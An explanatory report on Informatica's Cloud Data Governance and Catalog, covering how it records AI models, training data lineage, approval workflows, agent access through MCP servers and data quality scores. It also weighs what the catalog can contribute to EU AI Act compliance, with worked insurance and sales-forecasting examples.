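# Informatica Cloud Data Governance and Catalog and its features for governing AI models

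## What the product is and who makes it

Cloud Data Governance and Catalog (CDGC) is a commercial data catalog from Informatica, an American software company that Salesforce bought in November 2025. Large organizations use it to record which tables and files they have, where the contents came from, who is responsible for them and who may use them. Informatica has also promoted it since 2021 as a way to govern AI models. In 2025 the company added an inventory of AI projects, approval steps for models, and a way to describe systems that combine several AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence).

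### What a data catalog does

A big company keeps its data in thousands of tables, spread over systems that different teams bought in different years, and nobody knows all of them. An analyst who wants last year's payments may find six tables that look right, with names that made sense only to an engineer who may have left. A data catalog is a searchable list of the company's data, with enough description to tell similar tables apart.

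An insurer might have a table, CLM_PAY_07, that holds claim payments. Metadata is information about that data, such as the table's name, columns, owner and last update time, and the fact that one column contains bank account numbers. The catalog stores the metadata, while the payment data stays where it was. Lineage is the record of where data came from, what changed it and what uses it. In this example, a nightly job copies payments from the claims system, removes duplicates and writes the table, which feeds a monthly report and a model that flags suspicious claims. Catalogs usually draw lineage as a graph. Someone who finds a wrong total in the report can use the graph to trace the error to the faulty step, and an engineer who wants to delete a column can see what would break.

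Each entry in the catalog is an asset. CDGC creates technical assets automatically when it scans a source system, so nobody would have to enter the insurer's table by hand. Business assets describe things in the organization's own terms, and people create them or promote them from what a scan found. For example, the definition of "claim payment" is a business asset, and someone has to decide whether the term includes legal costs and write that down. The catalog helps with data governance but leaves much of the work to people. Data governance is the wider practice in which an organization decides who owns which data, what counts as correct and who may see it, and then checks that people comply.

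*Informatica unifies Data Governance and Catalog Cloud*, Techzine's report on the product's launch, gives the example of a user who searches for "customer". The user can open the associated data model and its lineage, assign a governance workflow (a configured series of reviews and approvals) and check who consumes the data.

Demand for lineage grew as companies began to move data from many systems into one central store. In the TechTarget article *Informatica brings data governance and data catalog to cloud*, David Corrigan, who ran Informatica's governance business in 2021, said clients increasingly asked how data had arrived, what it had been joined with and how it had changed along the way. Hyoun Park of the analyst firm Amalgam Insights said in the same article that machine learning data changes hands many times between its discovery and a model's output, and that each handoff can create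 compliance, security or trust problems.

### The parts around the catalog

Cloud Data Governance and Catalog (CDGC) is one service within Informatica's Intelligent Data Management Cloud (IDMC), a suite introduced in April 2021. Other services in the suite move data between systems, test its quality, protect private information and manage master data, the single agreed record for each customer, product or supplier. According to Corrigan, the services share a common layer for metadata and administration. Customers pay for what they use with credits called Informatica Processing Units, which work across the suite.

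Three other names come up constantly in Informatica's material, and it helps to keep them apart from the catalog proper.

Administrators set up scans in Metadata Command Center. They register a catalog source, such as the data platform Databricks, and choose what the scan collects. The results appear in CDGC as technical assets, so most catalog users don't need to open Metadata Command Center.

CLAIRE is Informatica's brand for the AI that runs through the whole suite. In October 2025 Informatica (2025) released the first "CLAIRE Agents", which, among other things, answer questions about a company's data and build data pipelines from plain-language requests. Informatica's chat assistant, CLAIRE GPT, runs on OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure and on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock, so customers that use CDGC to list their AI systems have good reason to include CLAIRE.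 In May 2026 Salesforce (2026) made CLAIRE "headless", so other programs can call its functions without going through Informatica's screens. They do this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. Salesforce also announced a Metadata Enrichment Agent, planned for release in the fourth quarter of 2026, that would write business descriptions and sensitivity labels for catalog entries. The agent would do some of the manual work that makes catalogs expensive to maintain, though someone would still have to check the descriptions.

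Cloud Data Access Management controls who can see which data. Informatica got the technology by buying Privitar, a British maker of privacy and access software. Informatica (2023) announced the purchase on 14 June 2023 without disclosing the price. On 2 August it reported that the deal had closed and that it hoped to have an integrated product by early 2024. In the resulting product, administrators write access policies in one place and CLAIRE finds the personal and financial records that the policies should cover, according to *Informatica Adds AI Powered Data Access and Governance to IDMC*, an article in the financial technology trade publication A-Team Insight. Informatica's October 2025 release improved "policy pushdown", which passes the rules to Databricks, Amazon Redshift and Microsoft's Fabric Data Warehouse for those platforms to enforce.

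An entry in CDGC can record that the bank account column is sensitive and that no model should train on it, but the entry doesn't stop a model's developers from reading the column. For that, a customer needs an access control from Cloud Data Access Management or from the data platform itself.

### From Axon to AI inventories

Informatica entered data governance in 2017, when it bought Diaku, according to Bloor Research's *Governing data with Informatica*. In July 2020 it also bought Compact Solutions, which added more scanning and lineage technology. By 2021 Informatica had two separate products that customers installed on their own machines. Enterprise Data Catalog scanned systems and listed what was in them, while Axon Data Governance held the policies, definitions and responsibilities. Cloud Data Governance and Catalog (CDGC) rebuilt the functions of both as a single cloud service, with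 technical and business metadata side by side. Techzine noted that most of this had been possible before, but in separate applications with separate search screens.

Informatica announced the product twice. On 13 April 2021, Informatica (2021) presented it as a preview on Amazon Web Services. The fuller launch came with a virtual event on 13 July, to which Informatica invited customers in its press release. The best single launch date is therefore 13 July 2021, although TechTarget still described the service as a preview then, with general availability expected later that quarter.

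In April Informatica wrote that the product brought together "data cataloging, quality, and governance". In its July announcement, it changed this to "data cataloging, quality, data and AI governance capabilities" and gave "AI model governance" its own paragraph. The July text survives in a reprint, CIO Influence's *Informatica Announces Unified Data Governance and Catalog As-a-Service in the Cloud*. Informatica wrote that customers would be able to see which models they had, each model's inputs and outputs, and how well each performed. They could also set policies to improve the models' input data and reduce bias.

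Informatica called the product the industry's "first integrated solution" for governing both AI models and the data that feeds them, but its press release doesn't compare the product with others to support the claim. Neither TechTarget nor Techzine repeated the claim in their launch reports, and Techzine did not mention AI models.

On 31 July 2025 Informatica announced "AI Governance Inventory & Workflows", which it described as a catalog of AI use cases that tracks models, data sets and approvals. Customers could define their own metrics for evaluating a model, scan and display its lineage, and set up the series of approvals it must pass. Informatica listed all of these features as generally available. It also listed them as new, which suggests that its "AI model governance" of 2021 offered much less than the phrase implied, at least for lineage and approvals.

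The October 29, 2025 release let customers model multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work together, and scan the inventory of AI assets in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. Informatica also offered selected customers a private preview of scanning and classification for unstructured files, such as documents. This is relevant to generative AI because much of what companies give chatbots is text that was never stored in a table.

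Bloor Research reported that CDGC had more than five hundred cloud users (presumably organizations) about six years after the Diaku purchase, and named 3M, Hershey, Blue Cross and Yamaha among the customers. Informatica's better-known figure, about 5,000 customers in nearly 100 countries, covers everything the company sells. Neither figure measures how many customers keep records of AI models.

### The Salesforce purchase

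Salesforce, best known for its customer relationship management software, agreed to buy Informatica on 27 May 2025. It offered $25 in cash per share and valued the deal at about $8 billion, net of the stake it already held (Salesforce, 2025). It expected to close early in its 2027 fiscal year, which began in February 2026. Salesforce later reported in a regulatory filing that it completed the purchase on 18 November 2025 and borrowed $6 billion that day to help pay for it.

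The final price in Salesforce's annual report is higher, at about $9.6 billion, of which $9.538 billion was cash. Salesforce does not reconcile this with the $8 billion it had announced. Judging from the accounts, debt is a likely explanation, because part of the borrowed money was for repaying Informatica's loans, and the list of liabilities Salesforce took over contains no such loans.

For customers, it matters more whether the catalog will continue to support all systems equally. A catalog is more useful when it covers more of a company's data, and much of that data is in systems run by Salesforce's competitors. When the deal closed, Informatica's chief executive, Amit Walia, described the company as the "Switzerland" of data management. In the same announcement, Salesforce promised to integrate Informatica's technology rapidly into its own platform. Salesforce can pursue both neutrality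 and integration, but both require time from the same engineers.

So far Informatica has pursued both. In May 2026 Salesforce presented a new connector to its own Data 360 product and made the catalog's functions available in its Agent Fabric Context Catalog, a shared directory of data and AI agents. It also promised CLAIRE on Amazon, Microsoft, Databricks and Snowflake platforms. On 17 November 2026, a year after the purchase, Informatica announced integrations with Microsoft's Copilot and Teams and more data governance functions for Microsoft Foundry and Microsoft Fabric, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch in *Informatica、Microsoftとの協業を拡大、エンタープライズデータを「Microsoft Copilot」「Microsoft Foundry」に提供* (2026). Microsoft competes directly with Salesforce, so these integrations are some evidence that Informatica has stayed neutral in the first year after the purchase.

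### Informatica's case for governing AI from a data catalog

Informatica's main argument is that AI governance builds on data governance. In slides from June 2025, the company said that data governance lets people use their data with confidence and that AI governance gives them confidence in their AI systems. Its webinar *AI Model Governance with CDGC* presented the catalog as a "metadata foundation" for answering questions about how an organization uses AI. In slides from March 2026, Informatica staff called AI governance "just another use case" for the same catalog.

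The insurer's fraud model learned from past claim payments, so it inherits any flaws in that data. To judge the model, the insurer has to know where the data came from, how complete it was and whether anyone had permission to use it for this purpose. The catalog already records this information for the payments table. Adding the model as another entry, linked to the table by lineage, takes little work, and the insurer doesn't have to buy a second tool to collect the same facts.

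This is persuasive for a model that a company trains on its own data, but less so for one it rents. If the insurer builds a claims assistant on a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Google, the supplier holds the records of the training data, so the insurer's catalog can contain only what the supplier discloses and the data the insurer feeds in.

It is hard to dispute that AI governance needs good data governance. Calling it "just another use case" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that a tool for governing data will more or less work for governing models. But a model can go wrong even when its data is sound. Every payment in CLM_PAY_07 could be accurate, complete and properly authorized, and the model could still flag honest customers because of a pattern it picked up by accident. Finding that out requires testing the model and watching what it does. Informatica's June 2025 slides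 include testing, monitoring and oversight in the life of an AI project. A catalog can record that somebody did this work and what they found, but somebody still has to do it. Informatica also has an interest in the stronger claim, since it already sells the catalog.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most published material about CDGC comes from Informatica or Salesforce, in documentation, press releases, slides and webinars. The documentation is the best guide to what the software can do, while the press releases mix finished features with previews and plans. Salesforce's financial filings carry legal liability but contain little about the catalog. The trade press provides outside coverage, though some of its articles are reprinted press releases. Gartner and other analyst firms rate the product, and customers review it. Collibra and Alation document their competing catalogs, with the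 same commercial interest as Informatica. Informatica also publishes surveys of data executives, one of which is probably the source of Salesforce's figure that 76% of data leaders think governance has not kept pace with AI. The EU AI Act is independent of the vendors, but it sets out duties for the makers and users of AI systems and does not assess any catalog.

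## How the catalog records AI models, training data and agents

CDGC usually holds two entries for the same AI model, a technical asset and a business asset. The technical asset contains what the development platform recorded about the model and its versions. In the business asset, people add information that a scan can't collect, such as what the model is for and who is responsible for it.

### From Databricks to the catalog

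Informatica (2026) illustrates the process with a model, built on Databricks, that forecasts sales so that a company can plan its inventory, prices and promotions. An AI product owner wants to build the model, and an AI governance steward has to approve it. The steward assesses the risk, grants access to the data and may ask the developers to track metrics.

Before the model exists, the product owner creates an AI System asset for the forecasting application and lists its data sources and stakeholders. The developers then train the model and log its versions and scores with MLflow, a tool for tracking training runs, and Unity Catalog, Databricks' catalog.

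Bringing the finished model into CDGC takes five steps. An administrator first connects Metadata Command Center to Databricks, then configures the scan. Besides metadata, the scan can collect statistics about table contents, using either every row or a sample, such as 5 percent of rows.

The third step is to run the scan. It returns the forecasting model as an asset of type "AI Model Core" and each version as an "AI Model Core Version". According to Informatica, the scan also returns experiment runs, notebooks, the endpoints through which other programs call a model, and some agents built on Databricks, along with their tools.

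In the fourth step, someone promotes a model version to a business asset called AI Model, which stays linked to that version. If the developers retrain the forecasting model, the scan can find the new version, but someone still has to check whether the purpose, rules and scores on the business asset apply to it.

The last step, governance, is ongoing. People assign stakeholders, connect the model to other assets, keep its scores up to date and submit changes for approval.

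### How models link to systems and data

The catalog describes the sales forecast with four types of business asset. A Project asset covers the whole initiative. The AI System asset describes the application that planners use, including its type and stage of development. The AI Model asset describes the forecasting model in that application, and Data Set assets describe the sales records the model uses. An AI System can include several models, some of them rented from outside suppliers. Stakeholders can also link an AI System to any other asset relevant to the same decision.

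The catalog labels the link between a model and a data set. Informatica's *AI Model* help page lists four possible labels: training, validation, both, or unknown. There is no separate label for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or for documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. A company could reasonably label fine-tuning data as training data. The chatbot's documents don't fit any of the labels, so the company would have to record their role in a description or a custom field.

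Scans supply some of these links by importing the lineage that the model platform recorded between data and model versions. Stakeholders add Data Set assets to the business asset, choose or correct the label, attach models to an AI System and create the other relationships. The graph for the sales forecast can therefore mix connections that Databricks logged during training with ones that a steward entered from memory.

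How much a scan finds depends on the platform. Informatica documents scans for three model platforms:

| Platform | What the scan collects about AI | Documented lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Models, versions, experiments, endpoints, agents and their tools, MCP servers | Between data sets and between data elements, such as columns |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Models, versions, evaluations, metrics, endpoints, agents, applications, data stores | From data set to model version |
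| Microsoft Azure Machine Learning | Models, versions, experiments, jobs, registries, workspaces | Between data sets and between whole catalog sources |

Informatica added Azure Machine Learning to the list of model platforms in April 2026, according to its *New features and enhancements* (2026). The July release notes include no new model platforms, but they do include cataloging and classification of unstructured documents, previously in private preview.

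Databricks has the most detailed lineage of the three, but Informatica describes that detail for Databricks assets in general, so column-level lineage may connect tables to each other without reaching the model. Informatica also notes that Unity Catalog keeps lineage for only 90 days. If the company first scans Databricks six months after training the forecasting model, the record of which tables were used may already be gone, and someone would have to reconstruct it.

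Informatica lists agents and data stores among the items a scan of Google's platform collects, but the only lineage it documents runs from a data set to a model version. If a company builds an agent to answer questions from the company's own documents, CDGC may list both the agent and the document store with no scanned lineage between them. Yet when that agent gives a wrong answer, the documents it read are usually a better place to look for the cause than the model's original training data. Informatica's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning* page lists no agents.

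### What an entry has to contain

Customers can load many models at once from a spreadsheet. Informatica's *AI Model* page on bulk import lists three required columns: the asset's name, the operation to perform (such as "Create") and whether to submit the entry for approval. If the third is blank, CDGC treats the answer as yes, so a customer only has to fill in the name and the operation. The model's purpose, inputs, outputs, rules and scores are optional, as is the name of anyone responsible for it.

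The list of architectures looks dated. It offers eight methods, including linear regression, decision trees and support vector machines, followed by "Others". None of the eight is a deep neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image generators, so a company would have to file every large language model it uses under "Others". A search by architecture couldn't distinguish those models from anything else in that category.

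CDGC has two predefined scores for models. Users can enter each as a number between 0 and 100. The drift score measures how far a model has degraded. The sales forecast, for example, might have become less accurate after customers changed their habits. The help pages don't specify a formula for the score or the period it should cover, so two teams' drift scores may not be comparable.

The bias score is easier to misread. In AI governance, bias usually means that a model treats some groups of people worse than others, but Informatica defines a higher score as "a greater difference between the predicted result and the actual result", which is prediction error. For example, an insurer's fraud model might wrongly flag 1 percent of honest customers in a majority group and 6 percent in a group that makes up a fifth of all honest customers. The overall error rate among honest customers would be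 2 percent. If the insurer entered that rate as the bias score, the score would look low even though the model wrongly flags honest customers in the smaller group six times as often.

The import page also expands MAE as "Model Accuracy Evaluation", but in statistics it stands for mean absolute error, the average size of a model's misses. If the forecasting model misses one month's sales by 10 units and the next month's by 30, its mean absolute error is 20. Lower is better, so someone who took the column for an accuracy score could easily read it backwards. Informatica defines the "Accuracy" column as how well data represents real-world things, so that column doesn't measure the model.

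Customers can fix much of this. Administrators can add custom attributes and more metrics, so the insurer could record the gap in false accusations between groups, and a company with many language models could add a field for the model family. Scans can also import results from the platform where developers tested the model. The Google scan collects evaluations and their metrics, and Informatica's Databricks example relies on imported scores that the steward and the developers agreed on beforehand. I would trust imported scores more than typed ones because they come from a logged test, but they exist only if the developers ran and logged the test.

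These help pages describe what a customer can record. Finding out how many customers fill in the optional fields, and whether the entries are accurate, would require inspecting their catalogs.

### Approvals and the history of changes

A company can require approval before a new or changed entry is published. An administrator sets up the workflow in Metadata Command Center, and CDGC opens a ticket for each change and assigns tasks to the stakeholders who must approve or reject it. The Tickets tab on the model's page shows which tickets are open or overdue.

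Since April 2026, administrators have been able to attach conditions to workflows based on an asset's attributes, relationships, stakeholder roles or place in a hierarchy. For example, the sales forecast might need one approval, while a model that uses sensitive personal data might need three. CDGC checks the conditions in order and starts the workflow for the first match. If a general rule for all AI models is listed above the stricter rule for sensitive data, a model that uses sensitive data will get the lighter review.

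Assets and changes can also bypass review. The April release extended approvals to bulk imports, but only for creating or updating an asset, not for adding a relationship or a stakeholder. If an administrator disables a workflow or changes its conditions, draft assets that depended on it get a "Publish" button so a user can publish them manually. If a company never configured a workflow, an imported model appears to get the default status, "Published", even though Informatica says this status typically means that stakeholders have reviewed and accepted the asset.

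The History tab records some changes that approvals miss. It shows who changed an entry and when, with the earlier and current values, and it includes added and deleted relationships and stakeholders. Informatica describes it as an audit log for compliance. Informatica's list of logged asset changes includes the description, certification and identifiers but not the drift and bias scores, so a customer that relies on those scores would need to test whether the log captures changes to them. The log covers only the catalog entry, so if a developer replaces the forecasting model on Databricks, the History tab won't reflect the replacement until a scan or a person updates CDGC.

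### Agents that read and edit the catalog

AI agents can now use CDGC through MCP servers, connectors that give an agent tools and data under the Model Context Protocol. Informatica's *AI Agent Capabilities for Cloud Data Governance & Catalog* (2026) lists three servers for the catalog: Metadata Search, dated May 2026, and Catalog Discovery and Catalog Enrichment, both dated July.

With Informatica's *Catalog Discovery* server, an agent can look up an asset's owners, classifications, definitions and related assets. Before using a sales table, for instance, the agent could check whether the owner has certified it. *Why Informatica Matters More Than Ever to Salesforce*, by the analyst firm TBR, describes a similar case in which a manager doubts a sales figure from Slack's chatbot and asks it for the source and the data quality score.

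Catalog Enrichment lets agents change entries as well as read them. Informatica added more servers in October 2026, according to its *New features and enhancements* (2026). One lets agents investigate how assets have changed over time, and another lets them create and publish the policies that control who can see which data. An agent that can publish these policies could expose data by mistake, so its own permissions are important.

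TBR complained that Informatica's May 2026 conference did "surprisingly little" to address who governs the MCP servers. The October release partly addresses this. Administrators can monitor the servers' use and give a client read-only access, which stops it from calling tools that modify data or run jobs. Customers can also list Informatica's servers in the registry of MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration software business. According to MuleSoft, agents' calls then pass through a gateway, though each new server still needs its own credentials.

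### The Agent Fabric Context Catalog

Salesforce built the Agent Fabric Context Catalog to show companies what their agents read while at work, which a record of training data doesn't cover. The catalog joins CDGC to Agent Fabric, MuleSoft's product for managing agents. Sharma explains the design in *Agent Fabric Context Catalog and the Future of AI Governance*, on Salesforce's engineering blog.

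Suppose the company gives a pricing agent access to its sales forecasts. The agent calls an MCP server, the server calls an API (an interface that lets one program request data from another), and the API reads a table. Agent Fabric lists the agent and the MCP server, MuleSoft supplies the API's activity, and CDGC describes the table, including its sensitive fields and quality scores. Shared identifiers join these records into one graph.

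Linking the API to the table is the hard part, because an API's published description seldom identifies the tables it uses. Many tools infer the link from similar names. When the API runs on MuleSoft and the table is in CDGC, the Context Catalog can read the connection from the API's configuration, and Sharma calls such links observed. For outside APIs, it infers the link from similarities in meaning, labels it as inferred and gives it a confidence score. If the score falls below a threshold, a human reviewer approves, rejects or corrects the link, and approved corrections improve later inferences.

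These labels would help an auditor, who could ignore every inferred link or check only the weak ones. "Observed" slightly overstates the evidence, though, because a configuration shows which data an API is set up to use, not what it read on a given day. Sharma describes a separate method for tracking what was read, in which MuleSoft's gateway attaches an identifier to each request and follows it from system to system. The company could use this method to trace one odd price back to the forecasts the agent used. Agents that operate outside MuleSoft don't supply the same information.

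It is less clear how much of this customers can use today. Salesforce listed both the Context Catalog and "headless" access to Informatica's services as generally available in spring 2026, but a Salesforce product page described headless access as a private preview, with general availability planned for the summer. Sharma writes that Agent Fabric is "moving towards" continuous checks for hallucinations, toxic output and changes in behavior, so those checks are still planned.

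MuleSoft's *Agent Fabric Release Notes* (2026) give firmer dates for some of the parts. Scanners that find agents on Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms came out in January 2026, and one for ServiceNow in October. Since August, customers have been able to block a rogue agent's requests to their AI models. The notes have no entry for May, when Salesforce announced the Context Catalog, and the features they describe in detail don't include confidence scores or the review of inferred links. Salesforce may have released those functions without listing them, but a buyer should ask to see them working.

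According to the same notes, MuleSoft can't control every agent it finds. Until a fix in October, agents and other assets that scanners had found could appear as managed, with options to apply policies to them. MuleSoft also removed the policy tab for agents and MCP servers behind some outside gateways, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, because it can't apply policies there.

There is little evidence from outside Informatica about how companies use these features. In *Informatica Unbundles the Monolith*, Shimmin (2026) welcomed the Context Catalog as a way to track which agent used which sensitive data, but left open whether companies would choose it over tools from their model suppliers. Shimmin wrote two days after the launch for Futurum, an analyst firm that discloses doing business with companies it covers.

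## Data quality checks and the requirements of the EU AI Act

Unlike its scores for models, CDGC's scores for data can come from tests that Informatica's own software runs on the rows, which makes them easier to check. They may also help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which will require builders of high-risk AI systems to show that their training data is good enough.

### How a rule produces a score

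A data quality rule tests the values in one column, though it can also use values from other columns. As Informatica's *Defining data quality rules for data elements* explains, the user picks the column, chooses a test and schedules it daily, weekly or monthly. The user can select an existing test or describe a new one in plain language for CLAIRE to draft. A separate service, usually Informatica's Cloud Data Quality, runs the test, and CDGC fetches and displays the score.

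In November 2025 Informatica built data profiling into the catalog, which examines the completeness, conformity, consistency and accuracy of data. In the insurer's payments table, completeness could mean that every payment has a date, and conformity that every bank account number has the right format. Consistency could mean that the amounts match those in the claims system. Accuracy would mean that the insurer really paid the recorded amount. To test this, the software must compare the amount with a trusted record. Without one, it can only test whether the amount is plausible. One of Informatica's examples checks a hire date against a date of birth, which would catch a hire date that falls when the employee was three years old, but not one that is wrong by a month.

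Each rule also has a label for the quality it tests. Informatica's *Data Quality Rule Occurrence* reference page lists six labels, which administrators can change, and the default is "Accuracy". If someone writes a rule that only checks for blank fields and keeps the default label, the catalog will present a completeness score as an accuracy score.

Informatica doesn't give the formula for the score on these help pages. The score is presumably the percentage of rows that pass, because anyone who imports one from a spreadsheet must also enter the number of total rows and failed rows, according to the *Data Quality Rule Occurrence* page on bulk import. If 200 of 10,000 payments have no date, completeness would be 98 percent.

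The company sets two cut-offs, a threshold and a higher target. Informatica's *Run data quality rules on assets* lists the resulting grades as Good, Acceptable and Not Acceptable. With Informatica's sample threshold of 50 and target of 85, a column with half its values missing would still be Acceptable, so a grade is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-offs.

Who ran the test also matters. An analyst can run a script outside the suite and enter the result by spreadsheet, and since April 2026 other programs have been able to upload scores. The rule has a field for the measuring method, which should show whether Informatica's software produced the score.

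The people responsible for the rule can choose to be notified when a score changes between two runs. CDGC can also open a ticket when the score falls below the threshold, but an administrator first has to turn on the Data Quality Remediation option, which is off by default, and then enable the tickets. Informatica doesn't describe these tickets as blocking anything, so developers could presumably still train a model on the data while a ticket is open.

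The remediation option also writes the failed rows to a file. Without this option, users can preview up to 100 failed rows by default, according to Informatica's *Score tab of a data quality rule occurrence*. CDGC calculates scores only for published rules, so a rule waiting for approval does not test any data.

These quality checks apply to data in columns. Informatica's July 2026 release added unstructured documents to the catalog, but the release notes don't mention quality scores for them. If an insurer's chatbot answers questions from a folder of policy documents, CDGC may be able to show that some contain personal data, but the insurer would need another way to check whether any are out of date.

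### A gap that the average hides

Data can score well and still have a serious problem. In an invented example, an insurer wants to use 10,000 customer records to train a model that prices health insurance. The claims history is missing from 250 records, all for customers in the south.

| Region | Rows | Missing values | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9,000 | 0 | 100% |
| South | 1,000 | 250 | 75% |
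| Whole table | 10,000 | 250 | 97.5% |

The column passes at a threshold of 95 percent. CDGC wouldn't open a ticket even if the administrator had enabled tickets, and the insurer could train its model on data that lacks a claims history for a quarter of its southern customers.

A rule run separately for each region would catch this. Adding the region as a second input to the rule wouldn't help, because CDGC reports one score for the whole claims history column, and a test that fails every southern row with a missing value still fails only 250 rows out of 10,000. The insurer could put the southern customers in their own table and run the rule there, or calculate the regional score with a script and upload it.

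Someone has to suspect the region first, though. Every row in the preview of failed rows would be southern, which would be a strong hint, but people have little reason to open the preview for a rule that passed.

Even the regional completeness rule can miss underrepresentation. Suppose 30 percent of the insurer's customers live in the south, but only 10 percent of the rows are for southern customers. Filling in all 250 missing values would raise completeness to 100 percent in both regions, but the south would still be badly underrepresented. The rule tests only the rows in the table, so customers missing from the table don't lower the score. To find them, the insurer would have to compare the table with its full list of customers.

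### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has four sets of duties that matter most for a data catalog. They concern training data (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV), automatic logs (Article 12) and the use of AI systems (Article 26). All four apply only to high-risk systems, and none is in force yet.

A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use or because it is a safety component of a product covered by Annex I. Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, so the insurer's pricing model would count as high-risk, but the sales forecast from the previous section almost certainly would not. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), a European survey, cautions that many of the systems it discusses may not be high-risk.

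These duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page explains that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for finishing the supporting technical standards. The Commission asked for a delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

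The delay became law in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Compliance guides written before summer 2026 may still give the old dates.

Other parts of the Act do apply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The first bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, followed by duties for the makers of general-purpose models in August 2025 and transparency rules in August 2026. On 2 December 2026, the EU added bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had to comply with the rules on marking their output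 by the same day. An inventory of AI systems could help a company find the ones these rules cover, but data quality scores have little to do with the rules.

The Omnibus also clarified that if a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that relies on this exemption may have to show that the system's design hasn't changed significantly, and a dated list of model versions would be useful evidence.

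### What the catalog can contribute to each duty

Informatica's staff have pointed out that the high-risk duties apply to AI systems, not just to models. The insurer's pricing system might combine two models with fixed rules and a screen for employees. Even a complete AI Model asset for each model would leave the rules and the screen undocumented, so the AI System asset is the better place to gather the evidence.

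| Duty | What scans and rules can supply | What people have to enter | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10: training data | Recorded origin and processing steps, quality scores | Original purpose of collection, assumptions, known gaps | Tests for bias and representativeness |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: documentation | Model versions, data sets, imported test results | Intended purpose, reasons for design choices | Signed test reports, risk management, security measures |
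| Article 12: logs | None of the required logs | Where the logs are and who keeps them | Logs from the running system |
| Article 26: use of the system | Quality scores for input data | Who is responsible for oversight | Actual oversight, stored logs, notices to workers |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also reflect the geographical setting in which the company will use the system, so the insurer would have to look for gaps like the missing southern records. Article 10 sets no percentage, so a completeness score of 97.5 percent doesn't determine whether the data complies, whatever threshold the insurer chose. The European Commission's *Article 10* page has the current wording.

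A company can meet these criteria with a combination of data sets, so the insurer could fill the gap with a second table of southern customers. It would then have to run its rules on the combined data, because scores for each table wouldn't show whether the gap had closed.

Article 10 also requires companies to check their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This may require data about ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. A new Article 4a, already in force, allows companies to use this data to detect and correct bias if no other data would work. They must control who sees the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterward. CDGC can label the sensitive columns, but other systems have to limit access and delete the data.

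A company has to write the technical documentation before it puts the system on the market or into use, and then keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, including where the training data came from and how the developers selected, labeled and cleaned it. Lineage can cover some of this if the scan ran in time, but the developers have to write down why they chose one data set over another.

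Annex IV also requires the documentation to state the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. The predefined bias score doesn't measure this, so the insurer would need a custom metric for each group. The person responsible must sign and date the test reports. An approval in CDGC doesn't meet this requirement, because it only shows that someone accepted a catalog entry. Since November 2025, however, customers have been able to add a web link field, which could point to the signed report.

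Purging a catalog source deletes the data quality rules that depend on it, except those imported in bulk. This matters for companies that keep evidence in the catalog, so the insurer would be wise to export its scores before it retires an old database. Smaller companies may not need a catalog for this, since the Commission has to provide them with a simplified documentation form.

The catalog contributes least to meeting Article 12. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For the pricing system, useful events might include each quote, the model version behind it and any error. CDGC's History tab records changes to the catalog entry, not events in the pricing system. MuleSoft's gateway can trace requests by AI agents, but only those that pass through it.

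**Article 26** covers deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system, whether they built it or bought it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Data quality rules are well suited to part of this job. The insurer could run a rule every day on the table that feeds the pricing system, with tickets turned on. If the rule scores each region separately, the insurer would learn quickly if one region's data stopped arriving properly.

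Deployers must also give competent people authority over the system, monitor it, suspend it if it appears dangerous and report serious incidents. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

A catalog entry can name the person in charge of oversight, but the name alone is weak evidence of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof. Better evidence would show what the reviewer may decide, when they must step in, whom they alert and what happened when the system went wrong. CDGC could hold much of that in custom fields if people kept them current. The article was written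 for the old August 2026 deadline, but the wording of Article 26 hasn't changed.

### Supporting compliance and complying

Informatica's marketing goes somewhat further than its documentation. In slides from February 2026, Informatica promised to "continuously monitor AI system inputs and outputs", detect drift and maintain audit trails. The data quality rules support the claim about inputs reasonably well. Another tool has to monitor the outputs, and the catalog can only store the resulting drift score.

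Another set of slides, Informatica's *From Data Chaos to Governed Intelligence*, lists the EU AI Act alongside the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and the OECD's AI policy work. An Informatica blog post, *Shaping the Future of AI*, also mentions Singapore's governance framework. These references show which rules Informatica has in mind, but they aren't evidence that a regulator or auditor has approved the product.

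CDGC supports compliance by helping a company collect and organize evidence, which could also be done in a well-kept spreadsheet with more work. The company that builds or uses the AI system, not Informatica, is responsible for complying. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes compliance with Article 10 as typically a mix of organizational and technical measures, including encryption, access controls and clear accountability. Of these, CDGC mainly helps with accountability.

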